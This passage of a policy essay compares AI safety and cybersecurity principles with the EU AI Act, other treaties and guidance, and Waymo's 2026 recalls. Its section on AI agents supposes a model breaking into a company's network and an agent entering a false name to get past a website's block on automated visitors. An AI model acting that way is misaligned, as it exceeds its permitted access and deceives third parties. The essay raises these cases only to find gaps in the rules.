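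Two days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They saw substantial risks in "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They treated cybersecurity as a field in which AI might do damage, so the declaration is mainly about misuse. The meaning of "safety" had also changed, from injuries caused by cars, robots and other machines in principle 8 to catastrophic harm from any highly capable model, including one that only produces text.

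The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote on 21 March 2024. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and encourages countries to support testing before deployment. It also encourages them to support ways for users and outsiders to report technical vulnerabilities and misuse, so it covers both meanings of cybersecurity. The resolution applies only to non-military AI, but the UGAI have no such exception, and EPIC's 2018 filing applied the Cybersecurity Obligation to autonomous weapons.

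### The Seoul commitments

The governments' texts left companies to decide what to do about a dangerous model. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made specific promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised safeguards against hackers and insiders to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Each also promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them.

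Of the texts since 2023, the companies' commitment comes closest to the stop rule in the UGAI's explanatory memorandum. The memorandum leaves open when to judge the risk, but under the commitment a company judges the risk that remains after it applies its safeguards. The commitment is weaker in that each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it.

The resemblance is poor evidence that the companies took the rule from the UGAI. The Toronto Declaration already had a version of it in 2018, and a policy Anthropic published in September 2023 was a closer precedent. Under that policy, Anthropic would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

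### Texts of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 about sixty countries and organisations signed a statement at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which again called for AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy but gave more attention to inclusion, sustainability and access. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government said the statement did not do enough on national security, and that week it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which was to concentrate on matters such as the use of AI for cyberattacks, fraud and making weapons. "Security" in the new name means protecting the public from people who use AI, whereas principle 9 requires institutions to protect AI systems from cybersecurity threats.

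In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue's first full meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue covers safe, secure and trustworthy AI, among other topics, but excludes military AI. It lets governments compare their approaches and places no duties on developers.

The newest text came out of a meeting that King Charles III held with AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), published on 4 December, calls for "prudence at the frontier" and human accountability, and says the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". Contributors included people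 from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Some newspapers reported that the companies had agreed to the principles, but the foundation describes them as participants and names no signatories.

*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, lists the headings. The seventh is that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". The sixth is that the principles "apply to the physical world as well as the digital". In 2018 the drafters of principle 8 began with physical devices and left chatbots out. Eight years later the organisers apparently thought readers would have software in mind and might need reminding about machines. None of the ten headings mentions cybersecurity, in either sense.

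Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that nobody has the job of checking whether companies follow the principles. The comments that John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, made for the Ditchley Foundation are closer to the UGAI than the headings are. He said engineers had to test and monitor systems, be able to intervene when things go wrong, and make clear who is accountable at each stage up to decommissioning. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whose warnings CAIDP had quoted in its 2023 complaint, wanted governments to act. According to The New Statesman, he said that recent cyberattacks and threats to encryption meant companies could not keep acting as if the decision were theirs.

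### Break-ins and unintended actions by AI agents

If a general-purpose model could find the weaknesses in a company's network and break in without human help, a criminal would only have to give it the company's name.

Principle 9 does not cover this ability, because the model is the attacker and the victim need not be an AI system, though it does require the developer to protect the model from theft. Principle 8 does not cover a break-in alone either, because the model controls no physical device. A model that broke into a water company and opened its valves would be controlling physical devices, but its developer would not have deployed it for that purpose, and principle 8 was probably not written with such a case in mind. The G7's question about a model's capacity to control physical systems fits this case much better. Under the UGAI, the developer's main duty would be the general one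 to evaluate risks before deployment.

An agent could also do something nobody asked for. Suppose a developer tests one on the live internet by telling it to collect public records. The website with the records blocks automated visitors, but the agent enters a false name and continues.

Neither obligation covers this case. Principle 8 does not apply because a website is not a physical device, and principle 9 does not apply because nobody has attacked or tampered with the agent. The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" describes the case better than the misuse of AI for attacks, since no person has set out to do harm. The UGAI's Termination Obligation does not apply either, because people can still stop the agent.

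Principle 8 has another gap because it covers the risks of deploying a system, and this developer is still testing. The assessment that should protect the public is itself the source of the problem. The developer could cut off live internet access during tests, which would be a safety control in the ordinary sense, but principle 8 does not require it.

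## Safety and cybersecurity duties in binding law and technical guidance

The Public Voice wanted governments to write the UGAI into national law and international agreements. One objection is that principles 8 and 9 are too vague for an inspector or a court to apply. A duty to "implement safety controls" doesn't specify which controls the maker of a delivery robot must install, or how to check that they work.

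Abhishek Gupta made a version of this objection in 2023. In *Bridging the intention-action gap in the Universal Guidelines on AI*, he wrote that organisations need accompanying details to put guidelines into practice, and he supplied some for both obligations under a single heading. He said institutions should model how a system could fail, build in checks and redundancy (a backup that takes over when something breaks), encrypt data, control access and train staff. The obstacles he listed were that nobody can anticipate every risk, that security measures can make a system perform worse, and that managers have to balance safety against the speed of development.

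Gupta's list gives the robot maker a starting point but no standard for deciding when it has modeled enough failures to meet its duty.

Supporters of the UGAI can reply that a principle should state a duty and leave the method to law and standards. EU product law has long worked this way. The law sets "essential requirements" for products such as toys and lifts, and standards bodies write the technical details. Authorities then presume that a manufacturer who follows the standard has met the requirement. Standards bodies can update the details as technology changes without altering the duty. This reply is good only if someone then writes the law and the standards.

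### The EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules while most regulators were issuing ethics guidelines and recommendations.

The Act's main safety duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, hiring or keeping a water supply safe. Others are high-risk because they are products that the law requires an outside body to check before sale, or safety components of such products.

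Article 9's requirements largely overlap with those of principle 8. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce them through design where it can, add controls for those it can't remove, and give users the information they need. It must test the system against measures it chose in advance, and the risk that remains must be acceptable. The provider must repeat this process throughout the system's life.

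That order settles when to measure the risk, which the UGAI's memorandum left open. The provider judges the risk that remains after adding controls. Whether that risk is "acceptable" is still a matter of judgement, and the provider makes that judgement first.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers can achieve robustness with backups and fail-safe plans, which are similar to Gupta's redundancy. For cybersecurity, the Act lists attacks specific to AI. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples a system learns from, for instance by labelling pictures of stop signs as speed limit signs. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake, such as a real stop sign with a few stickers on it. Providers must also guard against corrupted ready-made components and attempts to extract confidential data.

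Article 15 requires protection that suits the circumstances and the risks, not the perfect security that principle 9 would require if read literally. It also isn't limited to physical systems, so the provider of a bank's credit-scoring model must secure the model.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test such a model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the computers that hold it. These duties cover the security of AI as well as its misuse for attacks that could cause large-scale harm. Companies had made similar voluntary promises at the Seoul summit.

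### Late standards and later dates

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but Articles 9 and 15 do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

| Duties | What they cover | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Listed uses, including credit scoring and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
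| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| Machinery Regulation | Machines, including industrial robots | January 2027, with further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Connected hardware and software | Reporting duties from September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |

The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were late. This is a problem for the reply to Gupta, because lawmakers had stated the duty and left the method to standards bodies, then postponed the duty too when the standards didn't arrive.

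A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A lift controller first sold in July 2028 could therefore still be on sale, unchanged, years later. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that a product uses only for convenience, automation or better performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The agent that runs a nursing home's heating is meant for comfort and lower bills, but it still counts because its failure would endanger residents. To be high-risk, it would also have to be part of a regulated product that needs an outside check, or of critical infrastructure, and an agent that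 a building manager has connected to an ordinary boiler may be part of neither. Principle 8 would cover the agent either way, because it controls the boiler.

### Machines and connected products

The AI Act has always left cars and aircraft to vehicle and aviation law instead of applying Articles 9 and 15 to them directly. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes technical rules in those fields. The 2026 amendment put machinery in the same position. The Act therefore has little direct effect on cars and industrial robots, the kinds of machine that principle 8 most obviously covers.

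The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers machinery, including robots, and replaces a directive from 2006. A machine's control system must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A machine whose behaviour can change as it learns must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must always be able to correct it. An outside body must assess safety components that use this kind of machine learning.

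For a warehouse robot, these rules combine the two UGAI obligations. The manufacturer has to consider that the robot might hit a worker by mistake and that a hacker might make it do so. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a commentary from a French occupational risk body, notes that this regulation also has no harmonised standards on AI available, although its essential requirements still apply. Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but those standards were late too, which delayed the AI Act.

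The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Manufacturers must assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable weaknesses, and provide security updates while they support the product. A high-risk AI system that meets the Act's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. The manufacturer must still show the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so checking for weak passwords would not remove the need to address poisoned training data. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars because vehicle law has its own cybersecurity rules.

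The resemblance between these EU rules and principles 8 and 9 is poor evidence that the EU took anything from the principles. Twelve years before the UGAI, the 2006 directive required manufacturers to assess a machine's dangers and design them out where possible. The AI Act extended that approach to software.

### The Council of Europe convention

An international treaty on AI now exists, but it is less clear that its content meets the request for an international agreement. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature. Countries outside Europe can join. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify.

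Article 12, on reliability, is the closest provision to principle 9. It requires parties to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliable AI systems, which could include requirements on quality and security. A party could therefore comply without adopting any cybersecurity rules. Article 16 is firmer, since parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

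Neither article mentions physical devices. An AI system that could kill people threatens the right to life, so Article 16 can cover a dangerous robot, but a government has to rely on human rights law to apply it. The convention also lets governments either apply its duties directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. The UGAI do not distinguish between public and private institutions.

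CAIDP contributed to the work on the convention, so its members had a chance to promote the UGAI. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists three political declarations that inspired the negotiations, namely the Council's 2023 Reykjavík summit declaration, the G7's statement on the Hiroshima process and the Bletchley Declaration. The UGAI are not listed, but a list of government declarations is unlikely to include a civil society text, so their absence is weak evidence about whether they influenced the convention.

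### AI in industrial equipment

Guidance from cybersecurity agencies connects the two obligations more directly than any of these laws. It concerns operational technology, the computers that monitor and run physical equipment such as waterworks pumps. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart wrote it with other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

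CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses "safety" only for physical safety and "security" only for protecting information and computer systems. It explains how a failure of one can cause a failure of the other. For example, an attacker who manipulates an AI system's data or model may be able to bypass the measures that keep equipment from hurting people.

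Under the guidance, an operator should first ask whether the plant needs AI at all, since an established tool may do the job. If the operator goes ahead, it should test the system away from the live plant, then on more realistic equipment, and only then in production. Data should flow out of the industrial network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in, so that an attacker who took over the AI would have no easy way to reach the plant's pumps.

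The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. Operators should decide in advance how badly the AI can perform before the plant switches back to ordinary automation or manual control. Staff need to keep practising manual control so they don't forget how to use it. False alarms are also a danger because they tire staff and lead to further mistakes.

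CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. Their guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure, but its definition of operational technology includes building management systems, so it fits the nursing home's heating. Under this advice, the agent could adjust the temperature to suit the weather, but a fixed thermostat should set the minimum.

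This is the kind of detail Gupta wanted, and it answers much of the objection about vagueness. But the guidance is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that international AI standards are mostly designed for office computing and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. For security, they recommend specifications from ETSI, a European standards body. According to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*, one of these sets out 13 principles covering a system's life from design to retirement. An operator that wants to follow principles 8 and 9 therefore has plenty of instructions for security but fewer for physical safety.

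### Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had trouble with freeway construction zones for most of 2026. Neowin's *Waymo recalls self-driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* describes six incidents in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

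Waymo issued a recall in June and restricted freeway driving while it worked on a software update, which is the usual form of recall for a driverless car. It reported the recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo gave two possible causes. The software might fail to recognise a construction zone, or it might give too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

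The problem came back after the cars returned to freeways. In November three of them entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety".

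Days later, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California. The company then filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed lanes, which the cars had entered 11 times, according to Hale (2026), *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Waymo said this problem had caused no collisions or injuries. The other recall concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

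Principle 8 first requires an assessment. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on 20 April, the day after the last five occurred. Regulators had also examined the service. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that in August 2026 a second state agency approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle. But the people most at risk in a closed lane are construction workers, not passengers, and the term "public safety" in Principle 8 includes them.

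The second requirement is safety controls, which Waymo also had. The DMV said the November incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions from the spring, so the controls didn't work well enough. Principle 8 of the UGAI, as worded, doesn't require an institution to show that its controls work. Existing law in California is stricter because it does require this. KQED reported that the bar stays until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

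The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so a reliable list of scheduled closures might also have kept the cars away, even when the software misread the signs. California already has a similar tool for emergencies. The rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* require driverless cars to leave, and stay out of, zones that the authorities notify manufacturers about.

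Waymo could have stopped the cars at any time, and the DMV could have restricted or suspended its permit. Cruise's experience shows that the DMV's power is real. Cruise, a former competitor, lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a human operator, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

The lack of injuries, which Waymo points out, is weak evidence that the danger was small, because eleven entries are too few to show how often a car driving at speed in a closed lane would hit a worker.

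Without waiting for an injury, the DMV barred the cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets. The UGAI's memorandum has no such middle course, since a project with substantial risks should not move forward. Treating freeway driving as a separate project would lead to the DMV's result, but the memorandum doesn't explain how to divide up a system.

The UGAI would make the most difference outside California, where the DMV's order did not apply. Waymo also offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It paused freeway driving nationwide days after the order. Principle 8 places the duty on the institution wherever it operates, so Waymo should have stopped freeway driving everywhere as soon as it knew that its earlier fix had failed, unless it had good reason to think the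 fault was confined to California.

Principle 9 seems to add less, because none of the reports attributes the incidents to an attack. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars had already required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles could detect and respond to cyberattacks. But the recall over hand signals creates a security problem, because a car that obeys police gestures more readily may also obey a thief in a reflective vest who signals it to stop. Waymo would need to test the new software with impostors as well as real officers.
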